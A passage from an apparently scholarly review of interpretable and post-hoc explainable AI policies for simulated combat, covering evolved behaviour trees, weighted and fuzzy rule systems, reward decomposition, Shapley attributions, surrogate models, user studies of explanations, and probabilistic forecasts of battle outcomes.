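| Open ground | One heavy and one ranged unit against five light ones | Went round Red, destroyed its base, then fought with the heavy unit shielding the ranged one | 8 wins, 4 draws |
| Choke point | The same forces, with a narrow gap between them | Blocked the gap with the heavy unit and fired over it | 15 wins, 1 loss |
| Stronghold | Four units guarding a base against 14 heavy ones | Stayed near the base when sight was limited, attacked early when Blue could see the whole map | All wins |
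| Town | Mixed forces, with Red snipers along the direct route | Waited outside the snipers' range for Red to attack, then took a safe route to the bases | 12 wins |
| River | Larger mixed forces and three crossings | Split up, held off an attack with one group and crossed with the other | 2 wins, 1 draw, 3 losses |

The win counts need careful interpretation. In the 2019 account, Masek and colleagues reported twelve wins out of twelve at the choke point. The wins in the town left the snipers alive, because most Blue units could not reach them.

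More importantly, Red never changed its behaviour. In the river battle its units held their positions until a Blue unit came close, and in the other battles each unit attacked the nearest Blue unit it could reach. Waiting outside the snipers' range works only if Red comes out to fight. The team gave Red much stronger forces to make up for its simple tactics, but a weaker opponent that adapted would still have been harder to exploit.

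### Watching instead of reading

Masek and colleagues chose behaviour trees partly because a person can trace a unit's behaviour back through the tree. But they describe the evolved tactics from watching the battles, with figures that show units on the map at successive moments, and they print none of the evolved trees. Their study shows that evolution can find good tactics in this form, but it doesn't show whether anyone could have learned those tactics by reading the trees.

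Readable logic may not be enough to predict behaviour. All Blue units run the same tree, and none of its seven leaves checks a unit's type or makes it protect another unit. But on open ground the heavy unit moved back and forth in front of the ranged one to distract the attackers, and it did best when it did not attack at all. This division of labour comes from the units' different speeds and ranges and from Red's habit of attacking whatever is nearest. A reader with only the tree would have to work through the whole fight, as the simulator does, to predict that one unit would shield the other.

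Some of the behaviour also depends on details of the game. Masek and colleagues acknowledge that Blue's opening move round the Red force was partly an artefact of units being unable to move diagonally.

Timing is even harder to see. Suppose the illustrative tree runs node by node and only its leaves use up a consultation. The artillery unit checks for an enemy at time 0, for a friendly unit at time 10, and for an enemy again at time 20. The order to move towards the tank comes at time 30. A light enemy unit covers a tile in 8 time units, so by then it has come almost four tiles closer.

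If the attack sequence checked for a friendly unit before checking for an enemy, the command to regroup would come at time 20. In ordinary logic, "A and B" means the same as "B and A", so a person who reads the tree as logic will overlook the effect of changing the order of the checks. Selection during evolution still acts on the difference because it affects the score.

### Rules with weights

In dynamic scripting, the method behind Toubman's experiment with rewards, people write the rules. In *Improving Air-to-Air Combat Behavior Through Transparent Machine Learning*, Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues (2014) gave each of two simulated fighters 31 such rules, each with a starting weight of 50. One rule fires a missile if the radar has locked on, missiles remain and the enemy is within 80 units of distance.

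Before each encounter, the algorithm builds a script from six rules drawn at random, with higher-weighted rules more likely to be drawn, and some default rules that are always present. If the conditions of several rules hold at once, a handwritten priority decides between them. Learning changes only the weights, not the rules, which helps keep the behaviour within doctrine.

The weights show which rules the algorithm came to rely on most. With ordinary dynamic scripting, the rule with the highest weight was the beam manoeuvre, in which a fighter flies at right angles to the enemy's radar to avoid detection. Its average weight rose to 387 for the lead aircraft. In a second version, the two fighters could send each other messages and rules could react to them. The lead's highest-weighted rule then turned it towards any enemy that its wingman was evading. Once learning had levelled off, the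 pair won about 63% of encounters with messages and 53% without, against an opponent that switched tactics.

It was less clear why these rules did well. Toubman and colleagues suspect that the scoring favoured caution, since losing one fighter counted as a defeat, and that the message rules gave the pair more ways to evade. They think more aggressive rules might have worked too. The pair generally took longer to learn when the opponent flew its patrol in the opposite direction. Being able to read all 31 rules did not settle whether this was a quirk of the experiment or a sign that the exact geometry of a formation matters.

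Yao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics Exploration Framework based on Genetic Programming*, go further and call weighted rule sets "black box systems", like neural networks. The two teams are describing different things. A single script of six rules fits on a page, and anyone who knows air combat can read it. But while learning continues, the policy picks scripts at random, and 31 rules can form 736,281 different sets of six for each aircraft. Freezing one good script removes the randomness, and the policy can then no longer adapt.

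Even a frozen script needs checking. Toubman concluded that dynamic scripting makes air combat behaviour much easier to generate, but that ensuring the results are valid remained an open problem.

### Fuzzy rules and ALPHA

A rule that applies only within 80 units produces an abrupt change in behaviour between 79 and 81. Fuzzy rules avoid this jump by treating a distance as partly "close" and partly "far". Suppose an enemy counts as 0.6 "close" and 0.4 "far". If one rule rates the danger from a close enemy at 90% and another rates a far one at 20%, the combined rating is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 20 = 62%.

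The number of rules in a fuzzy system grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With five categories for each of five inputs, a complete set needs 5⁵ = 3,125 rules. ALPHA, a simulated opponent for training fighter pilots, avoids this by splitting decisions into a tree of smaller fuzzy systems. *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control* (Ernest and Cohen, 2016) describes the part that rates how threatened an aircraft is. One system turns the distance and the two aircraft's altitudes into an effective range. Another combines that range with the enemy's bearing and turning rate to give a rating from 0 to 100%. With five categories throughout, the two systems need 125 + 125 = 250 rules. However, the split may miss interactions between inputs that are handled in separate systems.

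A learning program called EVE set the rules, categories and thresholds. It bred ALPHA controllers and scored them in a detailed US Air Force simulator, at first against an existing scripted controller and later against fixed versions of ALPHA. A controller lost points whenever one of its aircraft was in danger, even if nobody fired at it.

In the published test, ALPHA flew four Red aircraft against two Blue ones, which had longer-range missiles and the support of a radar plane. Gene Lee, a retired Air Force colonel and a co-author of the paper, could easily beat the older scripted controller. He never scored a kill against ALPHA, which shot him down every time. Ernest and Cohen do not say how many times he flew, and they leave formal results to later papers. On a single processor core, ALPHA could take in the sensor data and update its plans for all four aircraft every 6.5 milliseconds.

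That is good evidence that ALPHA, in simulation and with a numerical advantage, was a difficult opponent for one expert. There is less evidence that people can follow its reasoning. ALPHA takes in more than 150 inputs, and Ernest and Cohen argue that it is transparent because it uses fuzzy logic, but they do not test this on readers. They describe an engagement in which one aircraft fires a missile that is not expected to hit, only to force the target into the path of a second aircraft's missiles. As with the evolved behaviour trees, the account comes from following the battle. Ernest and Cohen do not print the rules that led to the shot.

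### When a policy outgrows its readers

Decision trees are simpler than behaviour trees. Each question in the tree has a fixed set of answers, and each answer leads to another question or to an action. In *Evolving adaptive and interpretable decision trees for cooperative submarine search*, Gao, Wang and colleagues use decision trees for drones that hunt submarines together.

A decision tree with ten yes-or-no questions on every path has 1,024 endings, but a person can trace any one decision by following ten answers. Explaining an action afterwards can therefore be easy even when the policy is too large for anyone to keep in mind, but predicting what it will do across many situations requires understanding the whole tree.

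Short programs can also be readable, but evolved ones are often long. At Sandia National Laboratories, Schaller and Pryor (2003), in *Developing Close Combat Behaviors for Simulated Soldiers Using Genetic Programming Techniques*, evolved programs for a soldier in a gunfight among walls, against a scripted opponent that never left its spot. The programs contained between 300 and 2,000 nodes. They could store numbers for later use, so the effect of a node could depend on something that happened many steps earlier. Even a tiny fragment takes some care to read:

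```
If (turn left) is greater than 0
    then shoot
    otherwise move forward
```

Turning left returns 1 if the soldier can then see the opponent and 0 if not, so checking this condition also turns the soldier, whatever happens next.

Evolved trees and programs tend to grow without getting better, a problem known as bloat. Crossover and mutation keep adding branches that never run or make no difference, and a score based only on the battle does not penalise them. The enemy check in the illustrative behaviour tree's attack sequence is already superfluous, because the order to attack fails anyway when there are no enemies. Deleting the check changes no decision with conventional stepping, but it brings the attack forward by ten time units with node-by-node stepping. Anyone tidying up such a tree would have to rerun the battles to make sure the policy had not changed.

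Limiting a tree's depth helps only a little, because a tree with six levels and four branches at every node can still have 1,024 leaves. Chikh Touami and colleagues left controls on tree size to future work.

Yao and colleagues also restricted the shape of the tree. They evolved tactics for a submarine lying in wait for a warship, using a formal grammar that specifies which nodes may appear where. Every tactic had separate parts for defence, approach, attack and retreat, and crossover could swap an approach only with another approach. They also made changes near the top of the tree rarer, because frequent changes there tended to produce tactics that followed the grammar but violated doctrine and did stupid things. A drawing tool converted the evolved tactics into diagrams for submarine experts.

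The evolved tactics gave no breakthrough for a submarine already in service. For a new design, the best 15% scored slightly higher than tactics that experts had written for the older boat. This small gain may be overstated, because each score averaged only ten battles and comparing the highest scorers with the experts' overall result partly rewards luck. Yao and colleagues withheld the evolved tactics as sensitive and left the experts' assessment to later work, so outsiders cannot judge how readable the tactics were. Specialists can also get the notation wrong. The paper's prose swaps the definitions of selector and sequence, though its pseudocode has them right.

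Sometimes a readable tree is only part of the policy. Chikh Touami and colleagues combined evolved trees with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. Their table holds 504 values, one for each combination of 72 situations and seven leaves. When the tree selects a leaf, the software normally runs it only if its value in the table is at least 78% of the best value for that situation. If the leaf fails or the software blocks it, and an enemy is in sight, a fixed rule makes the unit attack if the enemy is in range and otherwise move towards a friendly unit.

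The table starts from zero in every battle, so at first every leaf passes. Later, the same tree may lead to a different action in the same situation. When every value is negative, the 78% test blocks nearly everything the tree selects. If the best value is −1, for example, the threshold is −0.78, which even the best leaf fails to reach. Someone who reads only the tree cannot tell when the software will use its choice, although Chikh Touami and colleagues describe the controller as fully interpretable.

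### Does readability cost performance?

One argument that readable policies perform worse than neural networks concerns scale. DeepMind's AlphaStar, a neural-network policy, ranked above 99.8% of human players on the StarCraft II ladder. The evolved trees fought much smaller battles against opponents with fixed behaviour, and in the largest of these, a river crossing, only two of six runs won. But scores in some of those runs were still rising when the search stopped, so the limit may have been computing time rather than the trees' expressive power.

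Masek and colleagues' comparison of stepping methods is more direct evidence. It kept the search, the leaves and the battle the same and changed only how the tree was executed. The version that is easiest to read lost all twelve runs, and a version with hidden timing won eight. The more readable version did worse there, though perhaps only because the available leaves were so limited. If the designers had supplied a leaf such as "stand between the artillery and the enemy", a conventional tree might have won and been easier to understand. But someone would have had to think of that tactic first, and part of the purpose of the search is to find new ones.

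The hybrid with Q-learning offers weaker support. Its best score was 26.44, compared with 22.0 for evolution alone, but the hybrid's score included a bonus for rewards collected during the battle. On the combat score alone, the population average in each run's best generation was 14.63 for the hybrid and 13.94 for evolution alone, a gain of 5% from a single run of each method.

By contrast, ALPHA's fuzzy rules beat an expert pilot, and adding readable message rules improved Toubman and colleagues' fighters. The results for the soldiers at Sandia suggest that a structure that makes sense to people can help or hurt. The best single program won 74% of its fights. Dividing the problem by room and evolving a separate program for each raised the best result to 78%, but dividing it into stages that a soldier would recognise, such as searching, panicking and fighting face to face, lowered it to 70%.

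Comparisons with existing systems are also inconclusive. The evolved trees scored higher than several general game-playing programs in every battle except the town, where a program that plans by simulating many possible continuations matched their score sooner. But evolution had fitted each tree to its battle, and Masek and colleagues concede that this was not completely fair to the other programs. In the TigerClaw battles, the neural network had the advantage because it had trained on the mission, while its rule-based rival followed general doctrine.

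None of these studies trained a neural network and a readable policy on the same battles with the same computing budget, or tested whether people shown a policy could predict what it would do in a new situation. It is therefore unknown how much performance is lost by making a policy readable, or how much better people would understand it. For small battles and a few dozen rules, the loss looks small enough that a designer who needs to justify each decision has little reason to start with a neural network. For larger battles, a tree may need so many nodes to compete that people can no longer read it, and the designer would then accept any loss in performance without gaining readability.

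## How well can a neural-network policy be explained after training?

A designer who accepts a neural network for a larger battle can still try to explain its choices with a separate method after training, which is called post-hoc explanation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024. Some explain a whole policy, while others explain a stretch of behaviour or a single action. The experiments closest to combat all took place in simulators or video games.

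### Splitting the score into parts

Some policies estimate, for each available action, the total discounted reward from taking it now and then continuing with the same policy. This estimate is called the Q-value, written Q(s, a) for action a in situation s, and the policy takes the action with the highest one. A Q-value of 4 for attacking is hard to interpret by itself because it combines everything the designers chose to reward into one number.

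Reward decomposition keeps the ingredients apart. If the reward is a sum of components, such as points for kills and points for survival, then

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

where each term is the expected total of one component. The equation is exact, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, provided that every component assumes the same later behaviour. Here is a made-up decision:

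| Action | Kills | Survival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Turn away | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Difference | 5 | −4 | 1 |

Attack beats turning away by 4 to 3 because it gains 5 on kills and loses 4 on survival. The separate scores also show how close the decision was. If survival counted for a quarter more, both actions would score 3.5, and with any higher weight the policy would turn away. As with the football model's weights, this calculation does not predict how a retrained policy would fight.

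During training each component has its own network, and all the networks learn from the same battles. After an action, the estimate for component i moves towards

Rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a*)

where Rᵢ is the reward just earned for that component, s′ is the next situation and a* is the action with the highest total there. Using the same a* for every component is essential. If each network assumed its own favourite next action, the kills network would count on a fighter that keeps attacking and the survival network on one that keeps running away. The sum would then promise a result that no single policy could deliver.

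*Explainability of AI-driven air combat agent* (2023) applied this method to an air-combat agent and presented two use cases meant to help AI experts and others check and debug its behaviour. In 2024 the same researchers extended the method from single decisions to whole regions of a dogfight. They had earlier trained an agent in a three-dimensional simulation and found that, when it fought a copy of itself from a symmetrical start, one side did better in some positions. To investigate, they moved to a two-dimensional simulation with nine actions that combine changes of speed with left and right turns.

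The agent earned reward for pointing its nose at the enemy (weight 0.4), being behind the enemy (0.4) and keeping a suitable distance (0.2). It trained against a target that moved at random.

Even single decisions were puzzling. In one snapshot the enemy was in front of the agent and within firing range, and the agent slowed down and turned right. The parts for pointing and for being behind contributed most to that choice. But the other actions had almost the same values, even speeding up while turning right, which the researchers had expected to score lower because it would put the aircraft in front of its enemy. The values also jumped between moments close together, so a person watching a fight could hardly follow them.

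The researchers divided the fight into the regions used in the air-combat literature (offensive, defensive, neutral and head-on) and computed each part's average share of the total in each region. Mirror-image positions should give the same shares, since nothing in the physics favours left over right, but at a distance of 2,000 metres the shares differed. In one defensive region, pointing at the enemy had the largest share, although a human might have put getting behind the enemy first.

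Two test fights from mirrored starting positions, against a target flying straight, showed the consequences. In the first, the agent turned left and closed in. In the second, it turned right and never got close. Twenty seconds into the second fight, slowing down had the highest total, mainly because of the part of the reward for being behind the enemy, while the part for distance favoured speeding up. The researchers concluded that the policy was faulty, and wrote that they could not have obtained this kind of explanation without decomposition. The two fights alone would have revealed the lopsidedness, but not which part of the reward was holding the aircraft back.

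The shares need more caution than the individual values. Suppose turning left is worth 10 for pointing and 1 for distance, and turning right is worth 10 for pointing and 2 for distance. Pointing makes up most of both totals, but the agent turns right entirely because of distance. Many actions in the study had nearly equal values, so a large share may often reflect what the agent expects from its position, whatever it does next. The differences between actions, such as the 5 and −4 in the table, better explain why the agent chose one of them.

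Decomposition explains a decision most directly when the agent uses Q-values to choose its action, as this one did. Many combat agents instead have two networks: a policy network that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward for use in training. Once training ends, the critic has no influence on behaviour. Developers can still split its estimates into parts, but if the critic rates attacking at 4 and turning away at 3 while the policy network turns away, the parts will show why attacking was rated higher and won't explain why the agent turned away.

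### Which inputs mattered?

Input attribution gives each input a number for its influence on the output. A popular method, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a payoff among partners according to what each contributed.

A hypothetical network's probability of firing depends on two inputs, the enemy's distance and whether the radar has locked on. When the enemy is close and the radar has locked on, the probability is 0.9. If the software withholds both inputs, the probability is 0.1. With distance alone it is 0.3, and with the lock alone it is 0.2.

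Distance raises the probability by 0.2 when added first and by 0.7 when added after the lock, so its share is the average, 0.45. The lock's share is the average of 0.1 and 0.6, or 0.35. The shares add up to 0.8, the difference between 0.9 and 0.1.

The number of input combinations needed to calculate exact Shapley values doubles with every input. The 17 observations of a unit in OpSim would give 131,072 combinations for each decision, so practical software approximates the values. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies how best to do this for policies.

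Withholding an input also requires a substitute value, because a network needs a number for every input. The software usually takes values from other situations, which can create combinations that never occur, such as a radar lock on an enemy beyond radar range. The network never trained on such cases, so its output for them is close to arbitrary, but the average still includes it.

Saliency methods measure how much the output changes when one input changes slightly. For a policy that takes in an image, the result is a map of the most influential pixels. This map can change abruptly after a small change in the input. Suppose a network's readiness to fire equals the smaller of two numbers, the closeness of the enemy and the quality of the lock. If closeness is 0.50 and lock quality is 0.51, a slight change in closeness alters the output but a slight change in lock quality does not, so closeness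 gets all the credit. If closeness rises to 0.52, lock quality gets all the credit, although the output has moved only from 0.50 to 0.51. Shapley values measured from a starting point of zero for both inputs would divide the credit evenly in both cases.

An operator watching the saliency display would see the stated reason flip while the aircraft kept doing the same thing. Neither method is wrong, since they measure different quantities, but the operator is unlikely to know that. Neither set of numbers includes the distance at which the network would stop firing, which might be what an operator most wants to know.

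### Comparing with the actions not taken

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for the policy to act differently. An example is that the fighter attacked but would have turned away if there had been a second enemy. Saulières notes that such explanations are under-represented in work on reinforcement learning. That is unfortunate for military users, because they are easy to test. In this example, a tester can add a second enemy to the simulator and see whether the fighter turns away.

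In 2025 researchers studied a simulated fighter jet that had learned when to engage through a form of Q-learning. They explained its choices by comparing factual and counterfactual scenarios, which they displayed as heatmaps. To draw such a map, a program can move one enemy to every position on a grid, query the network each time, and colour the position by the preferred action or its value. The map then shows where the policy switches from attack to retreat. Because the program queries the policy itself, the map is accurate for the situations it covers. However, it shows only two quantities at a time, and the boundary between attack and retreat may shift when fuel is low or a wingman is missing.

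Developers can also compare actions in a simulator. They return to the moment of decision, force the policy to take the alternative action, hand control back to it and repeat this over many rollouts. For example, attacking might lead to a kill in 60 of 100 rollouts and the loss of the aircraft in 30, while turning away might lead to 10 kills and 5 losses. These numbers come from simulated fights and do not depend on a critic's estimates.

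The comparison is somewhat biased against turning away, because after the forced turn the policy has to continue from a position that it would not have chosen and may seldom have met in training. It may turn straight back towards the enemy or fly badly, which would make turning away look worse than it would be for a pilot who carried the manoeuvre through.

The reason for one aircraft's action may lie in what another is doing. Turning away can be pointless for a single fighter but work very well for a pair, if the enemy follows and exposes itself to the wingman. A decomposition for one aircraft would show a poor score for kills and miss the purpose of the manoeuvre. In *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics*, Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues (2025) review explanation methods for groups of agents and adapt several to simulated air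 combat. They want to connect learned tactics with reasoning that people recognise, for use in planning and in training personnel. Their institute, SUPSI in Switzerland, reports that the research won a best paper award at a NATO symposium, which is good evidence of military interest but much weaker evidence that the explanations are right.

### Finding the moments worth explaining

Some methods first look for the moments that deserve attention, because explaining every decision in a battle would overwhelm the reader. Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022), in *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such moments in the behaviour of a learned Blue force in StarCraft II. Blue started with infantry and had to destroy a command centre. It could also win reinforcements, either tanks or ground-attack aircraft, by defeating the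 guards at buildings on the flanks. Blue destroyed the centre in 36% of 1,000 rollouts, lost all its units in 25% and ran out of time in the rest.

The researchers computed several measures at every step. One is confidence:

confidence = 1 − 2J

J measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions, from 0 when one action has all of it to 1 when every action has an equal share. With two actions, an even split gives a confidence of −1 and certainty gives 1. A split of 90% to 10% gives only 0.06, so a confidence near the middle of the range can still mean a clear preference.

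Another measure, incongruity, captures surprise:

incongruity = rₜ + γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁)

Here V is the critic's estimate of future reward, and rₜ is the reward just received. The result is positive if the last step brought more than the critic expected. An operator could treat a large positive or negative value as a warning that events are not going as they did in training.

The measures revealed a weakness that the success rate alone would not have shown. The policy was confident when ordering aircraft but unsure when ordering tanks. When the researchers grouped the rollouts by the pattern of these measures, the rollouts in the groups where Blue won typically ended with the tanks wandering around the map.

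Around step 85 of one rollout, the policy's confidence in its aircraft suddenly dropped. In the replay, the aircraft had stopped attacking the undefended command centre and turned back, while the ground units took on enemy infantry. Sequeira and colleagues suggest keeping the ground units out of such fights whenever Blue has aircraft, either by instructing the policy during use or by changing its reward and retraining it.

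The team also used SHAP to look for the causes of the drop, but applied it to a separate model made of sets of decision trees. They trained the trees to predict each measure from 529 descriptive features, such as the health of each side and the distance to the command centre. The attributions explain the policy only as far as the trees predict it well. The trees gave poor predictions for incongruity and for goal conduciveness, which tracks how fast the critic's estimate is rising, and the team did not use them. Some of the 529 features also describe the policy's own orders, so an explanation that attributes low confidence to the aircraft no longer attacking the centre partly explains one output of the policy by another.

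The names of the measures can also mislead. Three of the five (value, goal conduciveness and incongruity) come from the critic, but for this agent the team had to compute riskiness from differences between the probabilities of the actions. Riskiness should identify situations where the wrong action would do great harm. Those differences instead measure how strongly the policy favours one action, and it can strongly favour one when the alternative would do no harm. Average riskiness was close to average confidence in two groups of rollouts. In one group riskiness was 0.71 and confidence 0.72, and in the other both were 0.36.

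*IxDRL* (2023), a later version of the toolkit, adds measures of randomness and of how familiar a situation is. The familiarity measure seems particularly useful for military systems, because an enemy will try to create situations that the policy has not met. But a handful of selected moments provides only anecdotal evidence about the policy. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) argues that such methods do not measure the policy's properties quantitatively, and that they have particular trouble when several agents act at once, because the notable events may be spread widely.

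### Copying the network into a simpler model

Another approach is to train a simple model to imitate the network and then inspect that model. Researchers call the copy a surrogate and the process distillation. Saulières counts 34 papers that build surrogates, half of them using decision trees.

The obvious method is to record what the network does in many rollouts and fit a tree to the record. This often fails when the tree takes control. Its first small mistake leads to a situation slightly different from those in the record, where the next mistake is more likely, and after a while the tree is somewhere the network never went. A method called DAgger (from "dataset aggregation") deals with this as follows:

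1. Run the network and record each situation together with the action it took.
2. Fit a tree to the record.
3. Let the tree act, and note the situations it reaches.
4. Ask the network what it would have done in those situations, and add its answers to the record.
5. Fit a new tree, and repeat from step 3.

The record then includes the places where the tree's own errors lead, with the network's answer for each.

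Whether the final tree is faithful depends on how agreement is measured. If a fighter fires in 2% of its decisions, a tree that never fires but copies everything else agrees with it 98% of the time but can't explain when the fighter fires. Small error rates also add up. If a tree agrees with the network on 95% of decisions and its errors are independent, it has about a 0.6% chance of agreeing on 100 decisions in a row.

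Comparing the surrogate's score with the network's catches the tree that never fires. But a surrogate could reach the same score by different tactics, and then it would not explain the network's policy, so their decisions must be compared too. *ReShap* (2026) applies both tests to decision trees and two kinds of linear model, trained on all the decisions the network makes in the situations it visits.

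Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026), in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, use the critic to decide which disagreements matter. Their surrogate divides all possible situations into regions and uses one linear formula in each. It begins with a single region. Where the critic expects the formula's action to do badly, the algorithm adds new regions and trains a formula for each. They tested it on simulated control problems from outside the military, with 20 runs on each:

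| Task | Network's score | Surrogate's score | Formulas, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer to a goal past a pit | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 |
| Drive a weak car up a hill | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 |
| Land a spacecraft | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 |
| Walk on two legs | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 |

A person can read the result for the car, which has to roll backwards first to gather enough speed. In one run the surrogate had three formulas. The one for the middle of the valley sets the force to −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567, where x is the position and v the velocity. At x = −0.573 the force is negative when the car is still, so it pushes the car backwards. Once the car rolls forwards faster than about 0.013, the force turns positive and speeds it up. Anyone can use the formula to work out what the surrogate will do at a new speed, but this does not prove that the network would do the same.

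For the walker, the surrogate needed about 117 formulas, each with 24 inputs, and still lost more than a quarter of the score. A version that placed new regions at random had 364 formulas and scored even lower, at 195.1, so a larger surrogate is not always a closer copy. Air combat with several aircraft probably resembles the walker more than the car.

If a surrogate decision tree plays as well as the network, developers could field the tree, which is readable by design, and would not need to explain the network. If the tree plays worse, it must act differently from the network in some situations, possibly the ones that justified using a network. A surrogate makes most sense as a rough guide to which behaviour developers should examine, with its findings checked against the network itself.

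Some researchers examine the numbers that the network's inner layers produce instead of studying a copy of the network. Saulières includes analyses of this kind for Q-networks. Researchers usually plot the numbers for thousands of situations to see which ones the network groups together. If it groups a retreating enemy with a damaged one, that may explain why it chases both. A person still has to work out what the situations in a group have in common, and their closeness on the plot does not prove that the shared feature caused the action.

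### Do explanations help people predict what happens next?

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, distil a policy into a decision tree with DAgger and extract the path that leads to the current action. The path is a list of conditions, which is tedious to read, so they give it to a language model, together with a description of the task, and the model writes an explanation in ordinary prose.

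Their main test used a simulated rescue mission in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The engineer might clear rubble as soon as it finds any or search every room first, and some moves fit either strategy. In 20 such cases where the agents were searching, the language model GPT-4 identified the strategy 90% of the time when it had the tree's path. Without the path it never did, even with examples of the agent's behaviour, because it assumed that a rescuer would clear the rubble first. Language models fill gaps with what is normally sensible, which is a serious fault when explaining a policy that may have learned something strange.

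Even with the path, the model identified the agent's specific goal in only 35% of those cases. This accuracy test also used handwritten policies, so the researchers knew the true reasons. A tree can easily copy a handwritten strategy, so the results for a neural network might well be worse.

The researchers then recruited 29 people, all from a university, and asked them to predict an agent's next move. Each participant made a prediction, read an explanation and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times higher with the tree-based explanations than with none, and participants did about as well with them as with a human expert's explanations.

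The same odds were 14 times higher than with explanations that the language model wrote from examples of behaviour, and 18 times higher than with the tree's path put into words by a fixed template. If the ratios are comparable, people did worse with these two weaker kinds of explanation than with none, although the study did not set out to test this. The template result also matters for policies that are readable by design. The template gave people the tree's actual conditions, but they did much better with an account, based on those conditions, of what the agent was trying to do.

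Participants showed no significant preference between the explanations based on the tree and those based on examples of behaviour, even though they predicted far better with the tree-based ones. In interviews, some acknowledged that an explanation did not match the agent's strategy but liked it anyway, because it could have been true of some other agent. Participants were also unable to spot invented facts. A military user's approval of an explanation is therefore very weak evidence that it is correct, and developers who collect only ratings of clarity or trust may choose the more persuasive explanation over the more accurate one.

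Zhang and colleagues concede that their explanations are not guaranteed to reflect how the policy decides. They argue that an explanation needs only to be faithful enough to be useful, just as people predict the behaviour of pets and each other from rough ideas of what they want. This standard is reasonable for someone working beside an agent in familiar conditions but poor for an investigator who must establish why a weapon fired, because an explanation that predicts most actions can be wrong about the one under investigation.

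Explanations also helped people in studies of groups of agents. In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), people who received explanations answered more questions about the agents' behaviour correctly. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) covers agents that each decide for themselves, and provides summaries of the group's behaviour and answers to users' questions. Its users also performed better, and they took no longer to respond. This is encouraging for work under time pressure, though a simulated task with no danger puts people under less pressure than a real one would.

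The best method of explanation also depends on who needs it. Shukla, Dozier and Henslee (2024), in *Learning behavior of offline reinforcement learning agents*, regard learned agents' inability to explain their actions as a major barrier to adoption in defence, and discuss explanation separately for the different roles in the decision process. The software company Kitware offers an interactive tool, *MIXTAPE*, for tactical planners, system operators and AI developers, but these users have different needs. A developer can spend a week comparing Q-values in mirrored dogfights to find a fault. A planner has time to ask for counterfactual rollouts before accepting a recommended plan. An operator in a cockpit may have time for one sentence at most, and would probably gain more from studying the policy's usual behaviour before the flight.

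## How can the expected outcomes of a policy be described over time?

*Conformal Prediction Intervals for Markov Decision Process Trajectories* (Dietterich and Hostetler, 2022) argues that a commander deciding whether to launch a policy needs a forecast, because explanations of past choices come too late. Reinforcement learning often produces one forecast as a by-product, the value of a situation, which is the average discounted reward still to come.

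Suppose an attack has a value of 3.2. A commander cannot work out from this how many vehicles will survive or when the force will reach the bridge, because the number, like a Q-value, mixes everything the designers chose to reward. It also averages good luck with bad. Compare two plans for a force of ten units:

| Plan | What happens | Average loss | Chance of losing more than two |
|---|---|---|---|
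| Steady | Always loses one unit | 1 | 0% |
| Gamble | Loses nothing 90% of the time and all ten units 10% of the time | 1 | 10% |

With a reward of −1 per lost unit and no discounting, both plans have a value of −1. Discounting would give the gamble the higher value if its heavy losses came late in the battle and the steady plan's loss came early. A commander who needs the force again tomorrow would probably still choose the steady plan.

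### Running the battle many times

An analyst can run the policy many times from the same starting state and record what happens in each rollout. The share of rollouts with a given outcome estimates the probability of that outcome.

Suppose each of ten units has a 2% chance of being lost at every step, independently of the others. The chance that a unit survives 35 steps is 0.98³⁵, or about 0.49, so on average 4.9 of the ten survive. But exactly five survive in only about a quarter of battles. Between three and seven survive in 89% of them, and two or fewer survive in 6%.

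A survival curve plots the share of units still in action against time. Here it is 0.98ᵗ, which falls to one half after about 34 steps. A policy's outcomes can also be described by the time to a particular event, such as the first loss. With ten units at risk, the chance of losing at least one is 18% in the first step and more than half by the fourth. A commander who must call for recovery vehicles after the first loss should therefore expect to need them early, even though a typical unit lasts much longer.

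The survival curve does not show whether units are lost together. Suppose the ten units travel in a single column, and at each step there is a 2% chance that an ambush destroys all of them. Each unit's curve is the same as before and the average number of survivors after 35 steps is still 4.9, but either all ten survive (49%) or none do (51%). An analyst therefore has to keep the number of losses in each rollout as well as the average curve.

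Rollouts with a time limit can also mislead. If a unit has a 2% chance of being lost at each step, it lasts 50 steps on average. But if the analyst stops every rollout at step 35 and averages the lifetimes of only the units lost by then, the result is about 16 steps, because the longest-lived units are left out. Analysts usually correct for this by calculating, for each step, the share of units lost among those still at risk, and multiplying the resulting survival chances together.

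### Statements with a deadline

A commander may have a limit in mind, such as a chance below 5% of losing more than two vehicles within ten minutes. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is a formal language for such statements:

P<0.05 [ F≤10 min (losses > 2) ]

The part in round brackets is either true or false at any given moment. F≤10 min means that it becomes true within the next ten minutes, and P<0.05 requires the probability of this to be below 5%. Another operator, "until", describes the order of events. For example, it can express an 80% chance of reaching the ridge within ten minutes while losing no more than two vehicles on the way.

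In the example with independent losses, the chance of losing more than two of the ten units is 3.7% after four steps and 6.4% after five, so the 5% limit holds only for deadlines of up to four steps. The steady plan meets the limit whatever the deadline, while the gamble breaks it as soon as the deadline includes the possible disaster. The formal statement is only true or false, so a plan with a 6% risk fails it just as one with a 60% risk does. Staff will therefore usually want the probability as well.

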